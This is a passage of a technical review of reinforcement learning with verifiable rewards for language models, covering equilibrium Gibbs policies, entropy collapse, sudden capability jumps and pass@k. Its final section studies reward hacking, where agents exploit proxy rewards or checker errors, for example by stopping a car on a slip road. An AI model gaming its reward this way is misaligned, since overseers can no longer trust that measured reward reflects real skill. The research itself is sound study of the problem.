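Song and Zhu (2026), in *Potential emergence in LLM agents*, tested the formula more directly, using tasks with few enough possible outcomes to count them all. They trained Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight language model, to choose the next step in a plan. In one task, the model picks which of eight safety tests to run after the current one. In the other, it moves between twelve checkpoints in the audit of a heat-conduction problem. Each prompt gives the current state and lists the allowed next states, seven in the safety task and four in the audit task, but not their rewards.

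Let $Q_{ij}$ be the probability that the original model goes from state $i$ to state $j$, and $T_{ij}$ the same probability after training. All wordings that lead to the same state earn the same reward $R_{ij}$, so the Gibbs formula carries over from answers to states:

$$T_{ij}=\frac{Q_{ij}\,e^{R_{ij}/\beta}}{Z_i}.$$

Training ran for eight rounds of four optimisation steps, with a penalty of $\beta_0=0.375$. At the start of each round, the current model became the new reference. If every round had reached its optimum, the reweightings would have multiplied together, and after $m$ rounds the model would have been at temperature $\beta_0/m$ relative to the original.

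Song and Zhu estimated the temperature that training actually reached. For two Gibbs policies with the same reference and reward, the difference in $1/\beta$ times the difference in mean reward equals the sum of the KL divergences in both directions, so samples from two rounds are enough to estimate the change in temperature. The fitted temperatures were higher than the ideal ones by a factor of 3.04 in the safety task and 3.45 in the physics task. After eight rounds, this gives temperatures of about 0.14 and 0.16, respectively, instead of 0.047. The factor came close to 1 when they used a penalty of 1.5 or more, or gave the model eight times as much training per round, as one would expect if short training acts like a higher temperature.

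With this one fitted number per task, Song and Zhu used the original model's choices to predict how every transition probability would change. Over all eight rounds, the correlation between predicted and measured changes was 0.76 in the safety task and 0.89 in the physics task, so a straight line accounts for about 58 and 79 percent of the variance. That is good for such a simple formula. But any method that shifts probability towards well-rewarded states would produce a positive correlation, so a sharper test would compare the Gibbs prediction with the ordinary policy gradient's.

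Their main result concerns the direction in which the agent moves between states. In the main experiments the reward depends only on the destination, $R_{ij}=u_j$. For any pair of states the formula then gives

$$\beta\log\frac{T_{ij}}{T_{ji}}=\Phi_i-\Phi_j+\beta\log\frac{Q_{ij}}{Q_{ji}},\qquad\Phi_i=-u_i-\beta\log Z_i.$$

Without the last term, a single potential $\Phi$ would determine the balance between forward and backward moves for every pair, and the agent's path would satisfy detailed balance. The last term comes from the original model's behavior and shrinks as $\beta$ falls, so training should make the agent's movements increasingly resemble motion down a potential.

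Song and Zhu used a correlation $r$ as an order parameter. They fitted a potential to the measured transitions without using the rewards, then computed the correlation between differences in this potential and the log ratios $\log(T_{ij}/T_{ji})$. A value of 1 means that the potential accounts for the log ratios completely. In both tasks $r$ rose during training, reaching 0.78 in the safety task. For Gemma-4-E4B, a model from a different family, $r$ rose from 0.10 to 0.51 on the same task, though with wide error bars. The theory predicts a smooth rise, $r\approx1/\sqrt{1+\theta\beta^2}$ with a constant $\theta$, so this is not a phase transition, despite the term "order parameter".

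A control experiment supports the explanation. Song and Zhu added rewards that depended on the particular pair of states. Training still raised the average reward, but as these pair rewards grew, the final value of $r$ fell from 0.78 to 0.46. The choices from each state can be in equilibrium, following the Gibbs formula exactly, while the path as a whole is not, because it circulates. A reward for always moving clockwise would have this effect. Lowering the sampling temperature from 1 to 0.7 also concentrated the model's choices and raised the reward without raising $r$.

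The tasks are small, and Song and Zhu defined the states in advance, though they note that real agents aren't given a list of states. The design also removes much of the feedback that makes reinforcement learning difficult. Every state has the same number of training samples, and each sample is a single choice with an immediate reward. The model therefore never influences which states it trains on and never has to give up reward now for more later. In effect, it learns eight or twelve separate choices, each with at most seven options.

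### Entropy collapse

The *policy entropy* of a language model is the average uncertainty of its next-token distribution, and it is zero if the model always picks the same token in the same context. During RLVR it usually falls fast. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, trained a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters. Its entropy started at about 0.25 nats, dropped sharply within 50 steps and soon came close to zero. Entropy fell in much the same way with one update per batch of answers as with eight, so stale data are probably not the main cause.

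Reweighting by correctness would not do this. Suppose answers are 1,000 tokens long with an entropy of 0.25 nats per token, or 250 nats in total. Whether an answer is right or wrong accounts for at most 0.69 nats of that. If right answers are as varied as wrong ones, the Gibbs policy could raise the success rate from one in a thousand to nearly 100% with almost no loss of entropy, and it would end up only 6.9 nats from the reference model. A model that always gave the same typical answer would be about 250 nats away. So unless right answers are far less varied than wrong ones, an entropy near zero means training has concentrated on a few of the right answers, as the ordinary gradient does in the three-answer example.

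In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found a simple relation between entropy $H$ and accuracy $R$ on test problems:

$$R=-a\,e^{H}+b.$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ come from a fit. When the entropy $H$ reaches zero, accuracy reaches a ceiling of $b-a$, which the fit predicts before the run ends. Cui and colleagues tested eleven models from four families with three algorithms and no KL penalty. In the first 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training, entropy fell by 73 percent and the models made 76 percent of their eventual gain.

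These figures agree with the law, which predicts that a model with a starting entropy between 0.25 and 0.5 makes 75 to 78 percent of its gain by the time it has lost 73 percent of its entropy. They are only weak evidence for the exponential, though, because $e^H$ is nearly straight between 0 and 0.25. Replacing it with a line over that range changes the predicted accuracy by only about 3 percent of the total gain. For models that start with low entropy, the law therefore predicts that accuracy rises roughly in proportion to the entropy lost.

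The Gibbs policy doesn't lead to this law. For long answers, its entropy per token is approximately a weighted average of the entropies of right and wrong answers. That also gives a straight line, but the line ends at full accuracy, with the entropy of the right answers. The fitted line ends at zero entropy, usually with many problems still unsolved.

### What moves the entropy

Cui and colleagues also proposed a mechanism. As *Taming Extreme Tokens* (2026) restates it, a natural-gradient step of size $\eta$ changes the entropy by approximately

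$$\Delta H\approx-\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(\log\pi,A),$$

where the *advantage* $A$ is how much better than average a choice turned out. Entropy falls when the model's favourite tokens are also the ones that do well. This formula belongs to the equilibrium picture, since it is the rate at which entropy changes along the family of Gibbs policies. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) derives a further term, $-\eta\,\mathrm{Var}(A)$ in the rate of change, which is never positive. Larger steps therefore push the entropy down further.

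Cui and colleagues reported that the covariance matched the measured changes in entropy. Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*, found almost no correlation, at most 0.05 for three models. They blame the assumption that entropy is uniform across the prompts in a batch. Their own formula, which adds the effect of clipping and the entropy of each context, reached about 0.4. That is much better but still leaves most of the variation unexplained. (Clipping stops an update from changing a token's probability once that probability has moved too far from its old value.)

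Under the Gibbs formula, adding the same constant to every reward leaves the policy, and therefore its entropy, unchanged because the constant cancels in $Z$. But Wang, Steeves and Liu (2026), in *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR*, prove that adding a constant to every advantage can raise or lower the entropy if the training answers come from a slightly different distribution than the model's own. For instance, when the sampler leaves out unlikely tokens, a positive constant sharpens the policy. In their experiments on a model with 2 billion parameters, the effect was proportional to the constant under such a sampler and indistinguishable from zero under exact sampling. So a choice such as whether to ignore overlong answers or count them as failures can determine whether entropy rises or falls.

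Random rewards provide a similar check. A reward unrelated to the answer has the same average for every answer, so the Gibbs policy is the reference model. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) analyses this case and finds that clipping alone changes the entropy, in the directions the title gives. Song and Zhu cite the result as a reminder that training is often out of equilibrium, and their temperature factor does not describe such effects.

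### How far the entropy law holds

In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) added an entropy bonus whenever a 7-billion-parameter model fell below its starting entropy. Accuracy on a set of competition problems still rose, and ended higher than in the ordinary run. If gains in accuracy required a loss of entropy, a run that kept its entropy could not have improved. They also computed rank correlations between entropy and average accuracy, which should be −1 for every benchmark under the law. The correlations ranged from −0.89 on a coding benchmark to +0.63 on one for following instructions, and most of those on the mathematics sets were weak.

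The ceiling $b-a$ also depends on the training method, so it is not a limit on what the model can learn. Cui and colleagues proposed two methods that restrain updates on the tokens with the highest covariance. According to the *Recipe* documentation of verl, a widely used training library, these methods beat the standard algorithm by an average of 2.0 percent for a 7-billion-parameter model and 6.4 percent for a 32-billion-parameter model.

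Keeping more entropy does not reliably help either. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compared methods on a model with 3 billion parameters and found that Clip-Cov, one of Cui and colleagues' methods, finished with some of the lowest entropy and some of the highest accuracy. The accuracies come from only 40 problems, so small differences mean little. *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026) reports that a plain entropy bonus often makes entropy explode and the text incoherent. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) explains that more entropy can be useless because a model can raise it by spreading probability over invalid answers.

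The law seems to hold best within a single training recipe. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' account of reinforcement-learning runs, suggests fitting the relation between entropy and performance to one's own logs. In one of its runs without Clip-Cov, entropy stayed high while accuracy fluctuated.

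## Sudden gains in ability during reinforcement learning

Some RLVR runs show almost no success for hundreds of training steps and then improve abruptly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, points out that if a dangerous ability can appear after a little more training, tests of earlier checkpoints give little assurance about the final model. The review calls such changes phase transitions but does not assume that they are discontinuous. A sudden gain in a single run is always a dynamical transition, one of the four meanings of the term set out at the start. It need not fit the other three, because learning from rare rewards produces the same curve without a posterior, barrier or large-system limit.

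### How a rare success grows

Take one prompt, a policy with a single weight $\theta$, and a probability $p=1/(1+e^{-\theta})$ of answering correctly, which earns a reward of 1. The expected reward is $p$, and its slope in $\theta$ is $p(1-p)$. A change in $\theta$ changes $p$ at the same rate $p(1-p)$, so following the exact policy gradient gives

$$\frac{dp}{dt}=p^2(1-p)^2,$$

where $t$ is the number of training steps times the learning rate. Starting from one success in a thousand, the policy needs about 1,013 time units to reach a success rate of one half. It spends 905 of them below 1 percent. The rise from 10 to 90 percent then takes only 27.

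Supervised training on the right answer gives $dp/dt=p(1-p)^2$ and reaches one half in about 8 units. The reinforcement learning equation has one extra factor of $p$, the share of attempts that succeed. This factor creates the same feedback that caused the plateau in the two-situation example of Schaul and colleagues.

Most RLVR runs use *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO), which weakens the effect. For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of answers, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In a very large group, that standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so dividing by it gives rare successes much more weight. But real groups are small. At $p=0.001$, a group of 16 contains no success 98 percent of the time, and the model learns nothing from that group because every reward is the same.

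| Training | $dp/dt$ | Time from 0.1% to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, on the right answer | $p(1-p)^2$ | 8 |
| GRPO, very large groups | $\big(p(1-p)\big)^{3/2}$ | 63 |
| GRPO, groups of 16 | $p(1-p)\,\bar s$, with $\bar s$ the mean standard deviation in a group | about 270 |
| Exact policy gradient | $p^2(1-p)^2$ | 1,013 |

A sharp rise in the average success rate over many prompts suggests that the prompts depend on a common skill. Under the exact gradient, the waiting time is roughly $1/p_0$, where $p_0$ is the starting success rate. Two unrelated prompts that start at 0.1 and 0.05 percent would therefore reach one half at about 1,013 and 2,014 time units, and an average over hundreds of unrelated prompts would rise gradually.

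*The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) reports a substantial group of training examples that keep receiving rewards throughout GRPO training but never improve. This contradicts the single-prompt model, which predicts that any prompt that sometimes earns a reward will improve. Updates from other prompts may cancel the progress on these examples, since all prompts share the same weights, but the single-prompt model can't predict which examples will get stuck.

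### A jump on an unfamiliar task

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) report the best-known sudden gain in RLVR in *RL Grokking Recipe*. They wanted a task that no language model had seen, so they invented a programming language for solving puzzles from *Manufactoria*, a 2010 online game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. In the family of puzzles they studied most, the program must accept exactly the tapes that contain a given pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 4 billion parameters, solved none of these puzzles in 128 attempts each.

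Sun and colleagues first rewarded the model only for programs that passed every test, and it did not learn because all the rewards were zero. They then gave partial credit for the fraction of tests passed. That score improved for about 100 steps and levelled off, with less than 0.01 percent of programs passing every test. When they switched back to the strict reward, the share of fully correct programs stayed below 1 percent for about 450 more steps, then rose suddenly, and the model went on to solve essentially all the puzzles.

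They call this grokking, but in supervised grokking the network already fits its training data during the plateau, whereas here the success rate on the training puzzles stays near zero.

These numbers are compatible with slow growth during the plateau. A hundred test puzzles with 128 failed attempts each give 12,800 failures, so the true success rate could have been as high as about 0.02 percent. Each training step used 768 answers, so a rate of 0.01 percent would give one success about every 13 steps. The rate could also have grown a hundredfold while staying below 1 percent. Under the exact policy gradient, a success rate that starts at 0.01 percent would stay below 1 percent for 99 percent of the time it takes to reach 50 percent.

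Two variations fit this reading. When Sun and colleagues stored successful programs and added up to three of them to later groups for the same puzzle, the jump came earlier, as expected if the run lacks successes. Convergence afterwards was slower, however. Training first on a related family of puzzles also worked in place of partial credit, but only with some families. A family about matching patterns prepared the model for the target puzzles, while an equally difficult family about comparing numbers did not. On a harder family, the model never produced a fully correct program even with partial credit.

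The same pattern appeared with a 14-billion-parameter model from another family, and in a second task, writing programs that simulate a ball bouncing inside moving containers. On that task the base model occasionally succeeded, so no warm-up was necessary, and the success rate jumped to about 70 percent near step 200. Sun and colleagues then tested how far the skill carried over:

- On new problems of the training difficulty, the model passed 70 to 85 percent. It passed 50 to 75 percent one level up, 15 to 50 percent at the next, and under 10 percent at the hardest level they tested.
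- On problems that combined two skills it had trained on separately, such as a moving container with gravity, it passed 60 to 70 percent, against almost none before training.
- On problems with a different kind of motion, such as a ball set up to repeat its path exactly, it stayed near zero.

So the model learned a method that it could extend and combine within limits, but the jump did not give it a general ability to simulate physics.

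### When easy problems unlock hard ones

Real training sets mix easy and hard problems, and training on the easy ones can shorten the time before the model starts solving the hard ones. In *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026) proved when such a mix produces steady progress and when it produces plateaus and jumps.

In their task, the model receives a starting state and a list of $L$ moves, and must name the state after all the moves, as in following a sequence of turns of a Rubik's cube. The model is a one-layer transformer. Its feedforward part can already apply any single move and stays fixed during training, so reinforcement learning only has to train the attention part to look up the right move at each step. The reward is 1 if the model names the right final state and 0 otherwise.

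By symmetry, progress comes down to essentially one number $q$, the score advantage that attention gives to the right move over each wrong one. The fraction of attention on the right move is then $1/(1+(L-1)e^{-q})$. At $q=3$ that is 83 percent for a list of 5 moves, 59 percent for 15 and 37 percent for 35, so one value of $q$ can be ample for short lists and inadequate for long ones. Let $\Delta_L$ be the probability of the right next state minus that of an unrelated wrong one. Huang and colleagues show that, once single steps are reliable enough,

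$$\text{success rate}\approx\Delta_L^{\,L},\qquad\text{gradient}\propto\Delta_L^{\,L}(1-\Delta_L),$$

apart from a small chance of guessing the final state. The gradient nearly vanishes at both ends. When $\Delta_L$ is small, the model almost never completes a list of length $L$, just as sparse reward stalled the solvable models. When $\Delta_L$ is close to 1, there is little left to learn.

When the model trains on a mixture of lengths, each $R$ times the previous one, short lists supply the gradient first and push $q$ up, which also helps with longer lists. If $R$ is moderate, the next length starts to supply gradient before the previous one stops, so progress is smooth. If $R$ is large, the model handles short lists almost perfectly, and their gradient is almost gone, long before $q$ is high enough for the next length. Then $q$ rises slowly, with hardly any visible change in reward, until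 it is high enough for the model to start succeeding on the longer lists, and their success rate rises sharply.

The theorem gives scaling rates for the wait between 99 percent success at one length and 1 percent success at the next. Let $d$ be the number of possible states and $C$ a constant that measures how decisively the feedforward part responds to the right move. If $R$ grows without limit as $d$ does, meaning that the steps in difficulty are large, the wait scales as $d^{\,C-1}$. If $R$ stays bounded, it scales at most as $d^{\,CR/(C+R)-1}$. Both expressions omit a factor that depends on the greatest length and the learning rate. With $C=10$, the exponent is 9 if $R$ grows without limit, at most 4 if $R=10$, and at most 0.67 if $R=2$. Whether or not $R$ is bounded, success at a given length rises from 1 to 99 percent comparatively fast.

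The mix of lengths is fixed, so training climbs the same function throughout. The order of learning and the plateaus come from the slope of that function, not from a comparison of free energies.

The results rest on strong assumptions. They hold as $d$ goes to infinity and for exact expected gradients, so chance discoveries play no part. The moves must form a particular kind of algebraic structure (a non-abelian simple group) in which wrong sequences almost never lead to the right final state. Huang and colleagues also acknowledge that harder problems in this setting differ from easier ones only in length, whereas a hard mathematics problem may also need facts or techniques that easy problems never use.

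Their experiments support the plateau better than the jump. In a small version with 96 states, a model trained only on lists of 5 moves learned them, while models trained only on 15 or 45 stayed on a plateau. Training on 5, 15 and 45 together let progress pass between lengths. With 5 and 35 together, success at 35 remained near zero to the end of the run, so the predicted jump never came. (The moves in this version were additions on a 96-hour clock, which the theorem excludes because their order doesn't matter.)

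They also trained two language models to multiply $N$-digit numbers. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained only on five-digit numbers scored zero for all 1,000 steps. When trained on every length from 3 to 9 digits, it learned the lengths in order of difficulty. With only 3, 6 and 9 digits, it went through long plateaus and never learned the 9-digit problems. This is good evidence for the main idea, because the mixture with every length succeeded with fewer examples of each. The comparison for a 4-billion-parameter model is weaker, because the coarse mixture went up to 18 digits and the fine one only to 10, so the coarse mixture was also harder.

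### New solutions or old ones

A jump in the success rate can mean either that training produced a new solution or that it made an existing one more common. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) could check which, because they trained their language models from scratch and knew what was in the data. Their pretraining mixtures included sets of solved mathematics problems in recognisable formats, two written as code and one in ordinary language. They then trained the models with reinforcement learning on school-level word problems.

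Within one pass through the problems, a model with 150 million parameters went from using a mixture of formats to using almost only one, and its accuracy rose most at the same time. The model already used that format at the start, so the abrupt change came from amplifying it.

Which format the model converges on is harder to explain. In one run, the model began with 62 percent of its answers in one code format and 28 percent in the other, and converged on the less common one, which was more accurate. After pretraining with twice as much data in the more common format, the starting mixture was similar and the less common format was again more accurate, but the model converged on the more common one and its accuracy fell. If the accuracy of each format stayed fixed, reweighting between the two could not explain this result, because it favours the more accurate format. Another factor must have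 contributed, perhaps faster learning within the format that the model used more often.

Much of the debate about new ability uses *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability $p$, pass@k is $1-(1-p)^k$. According to Sun and colleagues, *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found that trained models beat their base models at small $k$, but that the base models catch up or overtake them at large $k$. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, pass@64 fell slightly by the end of training while single-attempt accuracy rose, and a stronger KL penalty prevented the fall.

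For example, suppose that method A solves 90 percent of problems, method B solves only the other 10 percent, and the model uses A 80 percent of the time and B otherwise. Its single-attempt success rate is 74 percent. If training raises the use of A to 99 percent, the rate rises to 89 percent. But with three attempts per problem, the original model already solves more problems than the trained one, and with 64 attempts it solves practically all of them, while the trained model solves about 95 percent.

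*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) turns this into a theorem. It models a policy as a set of weights on strategies that all prompts share. Training multiplies each strategy's weight by $e^{\tau f}$, where $f$ is the strategy's average success rate and $\tau$ grows with training. This is the earlier Gibbs policy with strategies in place of answers. If each strategy can solve some prompts that no other strategy can, any update that raises pass@1 must lower the success rate on at least one prompt. If, in addition, only strategies with below-average success can solve the hardest prompts, the base model's pass@k must exceed the trained model's at large enough $k$.

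The result depends on both conditions. Liu gives a case in which every strategy is the best on some prompt but not the only one that can solve it, and pass@1 can rise without lowering the success rate on any prompt. Crossover need not occur if a generally successful strategy also covers the hardest prompts. Sharing one policy across prompts also matters, because exact gradient training with a separate policy for every prompt would never lower any prompt's success rate.

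Liu concludes that reinforcement learning cannot widen the frontier of what a model can solve, only move along it. The theorem does not establish this for language models, because it assumes a fixed list of strategies, each with a fixed chance of success on each prompt. Training can neither improve a strategy nor assemble a new one, so the conclusion largely follows from the assumptions. The evidence from real models is also slim. In published results for a 7-billion-parameter model on a set of olympiad problems, the trained model's lead shrinks from 14.9 percentage points at one attempt to 3.0 at 64, and becomes a deficit of 0.8 at 256. On an easier set, the trained model does not fall behind within 256 attempts.

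Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) used chess to examine individual choices in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*. They pretrained language models on human games, fine-tuned them to write out candidate lines of play, and then rewarded them for solving puzzles. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened right moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it more often raised a right move from below 5 percent probability into the top three, but it also more often strengthened a wrong move that the model already preferred.

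The lifted moves are weaker evidence of discovery than they seem, because a chess position commonly has around 30 legal moves, so a move with 4 percent probability is no rarer than average. Training also raised the probability of some wrong moves. Reweighting each position's moves by reward cannot do this, since the Gibbs policy never raises the probability of an answer that earns nothing. Updates from other positions probably caused it. Mixed effects like these may explain why single-attempt accuracy rose steadily while pass@16 stayed nearly flat in the larger models.

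The strongest case that reinforcement learning can produce a new ability comes from *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026). They pretrained a small transformer on strings of symbols that it could expand or contract by fixed rules, one rule at a time. In the reinforcement-learning task, the model had to reduce a long string to a single symbol within 256 tokens, which was too few to solve the harder problems by applying one rule per step. On the two hardest levels, the pretrained model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts each. After training with a reward only for the final symbol, the model solved such problems reliably within 16 attempts.

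Abdulsalam and colleagues knew all the rules, so they could classify every step. Early in training, successful answers consisted mostly of single-rule steps. Around iteration 5,000, the model began to merge several rules into one valid step. For example, if *ae* contracts to *c* and *bc* contracts to *a*, it learned to go straight from *bae* to *a*. The shift was delayed but gradual, with merged steps overtaking single-rule steps around iteration 12,500.

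The model's ability to merge steps also depended on its pretraining data. It later learned to merge contractions when they had followed one another in that data, but largely failed to learn this when the overall share of contractions was the same and fewer came in a row. Fine-tuning on the model's own successful answers, an alternative to reinforcement learning, improved performance faster at first and then stalled. It trained the model to copy every step of a successful answer, including invalid shortcuts that happened not to spoil the result. GRPO also uses failed answers, so it suppresses kinds of steps that are more common in failed answers than in successful ones.

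They found a similar effect when Qwen3-4B was trained to simplify logic circuits. After fine-tuning on single steps, the model rarely solved problems that needed merged steps, even in 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, given 16 attempts, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 problems at each of four increasing levels of difficulty. In 7 of 9 circuits, it also correctly applied one kind of merged step that training had never required.

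A sudden gain can be both a new ability and an amplification of existing behavior. A softmax model gives every answer some probability, however small. Suppose a solution needs three unusual steps and the model takes each with probability 0.01. The whole solution then appears about once in a million attempts, too rarely for any test of the base model to detect. If easier problems reward the steps separately and raise each probability to 0.5, the whole solution succeeds one time in eight. Training has only amplified steps the model could already take, but the full solution is new for practical purposes. This probably happened in the string and circuit tasks, and perhaps in *Manufactoria*, where training on related puzzles could replace partial credit.

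### Telling a transition from fast growth

Four measurements could separate a true transition from growth that is merely fast.

**Plotting the success rate on a logarithmic scale** would show what happens during the plateau. If a rare solution is growing under the exact policy gradient, then while $p$ is small,

$$\frac1p\approx\frac1{p_0}-t,$$

so a plot of $1/p$ falls in a straight line and reaches zero at about the time of the jump. With GRPO in groups of 16, the line is about four times as steep. This would even allow a forecast. If $p$ rises from 0.1 to 0.125 percent in 100 steps, $1/p$ falls from 1,000 to 800, and the jump should come around step 500. If the model instead stumbles on a solution by luck, there should be no trend beforehand, and the time of the jump should vary widely between random seeds. The obstacle is cost, since telling 0.1 from 0.125 percent reliably takes a few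 hundred thousand answers per checkpoint. None of the RLVR studies above reports such a curve across a jump. Abdulsalam and colleagues sampled heavily, but only from the starting model.

Measuring after every update is feasible on a small scale. *Phantom Transitions in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) did this for 50 steps of fine-tuning, without reinforcement learning, on a model with 360 million parameters. For one sentence, the largest single-step change was 33.7 times the average, where 50 would mean that all the change happened in one step. Whether the change for a sentence was sudden or gradual depended on the product of the learning rate and a number specific to that sentence, with the boundary near $7\times10^{-6}$. A sudden change that becomes gradual at a lower learning rate reflects the size of the steps, so repeating an RLVR run at a lower rate would also be a useful check.

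**Varying the size of the system** is the standard test in physics, but it can mislead here. In the single-prompt model, the rise from 10 to 90 percent success always takes about 27 time units, while the wait before it grows as $1/p_0$, where $p_0$ is the starting success rate. If larger problems start with lower success rates, their curves look sharper when plotted as a fraction of the whole run, even though they all follow the same smooth equation. A better test is to vary a setting such as the spacing of difficulties, train each run until it settles, and check whether the final results switch more sharply in larger systems, as Bi and colleagues did for grokking on modular addition. Sun and colleagues and Huang and colleagues each used only two model sizes, which is too few. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) does report a threshold in a control setting, the checker's error rate, which the next section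 discusses.

**Looking for hysteresis** means changing a setting slowly in one direction and then back, to see whether the model switches at the same point both ways. The RL perceptron should switch at different points in its hybrid-hard regime, where two solutions are stable. A policy with a KL penalty and a fixed reward has only one optimum, so if the network can represent it and training can reach it, any gap between the two switching points should shrink as the change gets slower. The change may have to be very slow, because in the single-prompt model the policy approaches its optimum at a rate of about $\beta p(1-p)$. A policy that rarely succeeds therefore lags far behind and can look as if it had a second stable state. A simpler test would start one run from a checkpoint before the jump and another from a checkpoint after it, with identical settings, and see whether they end in the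 same place. None of these studies ran either test.

**Measuring the LLC across the jump** would test the link to singular learning theory, which predicts a rise when a more complex solution replaces a simpler one. Elliott and colleagues have done this in their gridworld, but none of the language-model studies here has. An LLC estimated from regret could jump with *any* large gain in ability, because a better policy has more room to get worse, as in the gridworld. Such a jump would therefore be weak evidence for the theory. Estimating the LLC from the ordinary prediction loss on a fixed set of correct answers, before and after the jump, would be more informative because that loss can rise at either checkpoint. Computing it also doesn't require the model to generate anything.

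## Sudden onset of reward hacking, and errors in the reward

The jumps described so far were gains in a reward that measured the intended skill. If the reward contains errors, the same kind of growth can favour answers that exploit them, and measured reward then rises while the skill declines. This reward hacking, like a new ability, can seem to appear suddenly, and some accounts call its onset a phase transition. However, the clearest threshold in the theory concerns random errors, which a model cannot learn to exploit.

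### A sharp fall in true reward

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, an early systematic study, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents in simulations of road traffic, epidemic policy and insulin dosing, and in an Atari game. The agents learned from nine *proxy* rewards, each slightly different from the true reward used to judge them. With five of the nine, more capable agents earned less true reward. In four of those cases the fall was sharp and came with a change of strategy. In one of these cases, agents controlled a car joining a motorway and earned reward for the average speed of all traffic, when the real aim was short journeys. Small networks merged into the traffic, but larger ones stopped the car on the slip road so that no other car had to slow down.

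Pan and colleagues mainly varied the size of the network, by two to four orders of magnitude. They also varied the length of training, the precision of the agent's actions and the quality of its observations, as checks in single environments. Better observations lowered the true reward only slightly.

Few of their networks can lie near a drop. The set of policies that they released for testing anomaly detectors has 10 to 23 per case, after they left out the ambiguous ones. That is roughly 3 to 12 for each tenfold increase in size. It is enough to show that small and large networks behave differently, but not to measure how sharp the change is. (Bi and colleagues, by comparison, trained 50 seeds at each of 130 settings to test for a transition in grokking.)

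A sharp change can also have a simple cause. The best policy switches abruptly when a second strategy's proxy return overtakes the first's, as in the policy cliff. A larger network may be the first that can find or carry out the second strategy. There was little warning in the rewards, because proxy and true reward were positively correlated in most cases, even in trained agents that hacked.

### A checker with random errors

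Suppose a checker passes a right answer with probability $a$ and a wrong one with probability $b$, whatever the answer looks like. Write $J=a-b$, the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. If the model is right with probability $p$, its average reward is

$$a\,p+b\,(1-p)=b+Jp.$$

So the errors leave the average reward a straight-line function of the true success rate. In the single-prompt model of the previous section, following the exact policy gradient now gives

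$$\frac{dp}{dt}=J\,p^2(1-p)^2.$$

If $J$ is positive, the share of wrong answers shrinks. At zero there is no systematic change, only random drift, and below zero wrong answers take over. Take a checker that passes 60 percent of right answers and a model that starts with a success rate of 20 percent:

| Wrong answers passed | $J$ | True success rate | Measured pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1 | Rises from 20% to 80% in 130 time units | 52% to 58% |
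| 60% | 0 | No systematic change | 60% |
| 70% | −0.1 | Falls from 20% to 2% in 502 time units | 68% to 69.8% |

With a perfect checker, the first rise would take 13 units. In the last row the measured reward goes up while the ability disappears.

*Rate or Fate?* derives the same rule for GRPO, which rescales the rewards in a way that changes the speed of learning but not its direction. It calls the change at $J=0$ a phase transition. In this report's terms, $J$ is a control parameter with a threshold at $0$, where the drift changes sign. The change is sharp only with unlimited training time. After any fixed amount of training, the success rate varies smoothly with $J$.

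A KL penalty also smooths the threshold. By the Gibbs formula, the best policy has log-odds of success equal to the starting log-odds plus $J/\beta$. If the starting success rate is 20 percent and $\beta=0.1$, the best policy succeeds 40 percent of the time under a checker with $J=0.1$ and 8 percent of the time under one with $J=-0.1$. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.01 changes these rates to 99.98 and 0.001 percent. *Rate or Fate?* finds the same kind of smoothing in GRPO.

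To test the rule, the experimenters trained Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems and flipped the checker's verdicts at random. They used groups of 8, no KL penalty and five seeds per setting. The model started at 12.8 percent on held-out problems. After 1,410 steps it reached 20.8 percent with the unaltered checker, 18.6 percent at $J=0.7$, 13.4 percent at $J=0$ and 0.16 percent at $J=-0.1$. The change from improvement to decline occurs about where the rule predicts, although no settings between $J=0$ and $J=0.3$ were reported.

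The single-prompt equation fits the speed much less well. It predicts that the fall at $J=-0.1$ should take over a thousand times as long as the small gain at $J=0.3$, yet both happened within 1,410 steps. Real prompts share weights and differ in difficulty, so we shouldn't expect an exact match, but a factor of a thousand suggests another cause. *Rate or Fate?* gives a possible cause, which is that the training software gave zero reward to answers over the length limit. This adds non-random errors and lowers $J$ further.

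The kind of error also mattered. At $J=0.3$, a checker that missed 70 percent of right answers led to 16.0 percent, and one that passed 70 percent of wrong answers led to 14.6. *Rate or Fate?* relates this difference to how fast errors die out late in training, but by its own formula they die out faster with the second checker. Early training explains the result better. GRPO divides by the variation in rewards, which is smaller with the first checker when success is low, because nearly every answer fails. At 12.8 percent success, in groups of 8, this makes learning about 1.25 times as fast with the first checker. Above 50 percent success, learning is faster with the second.

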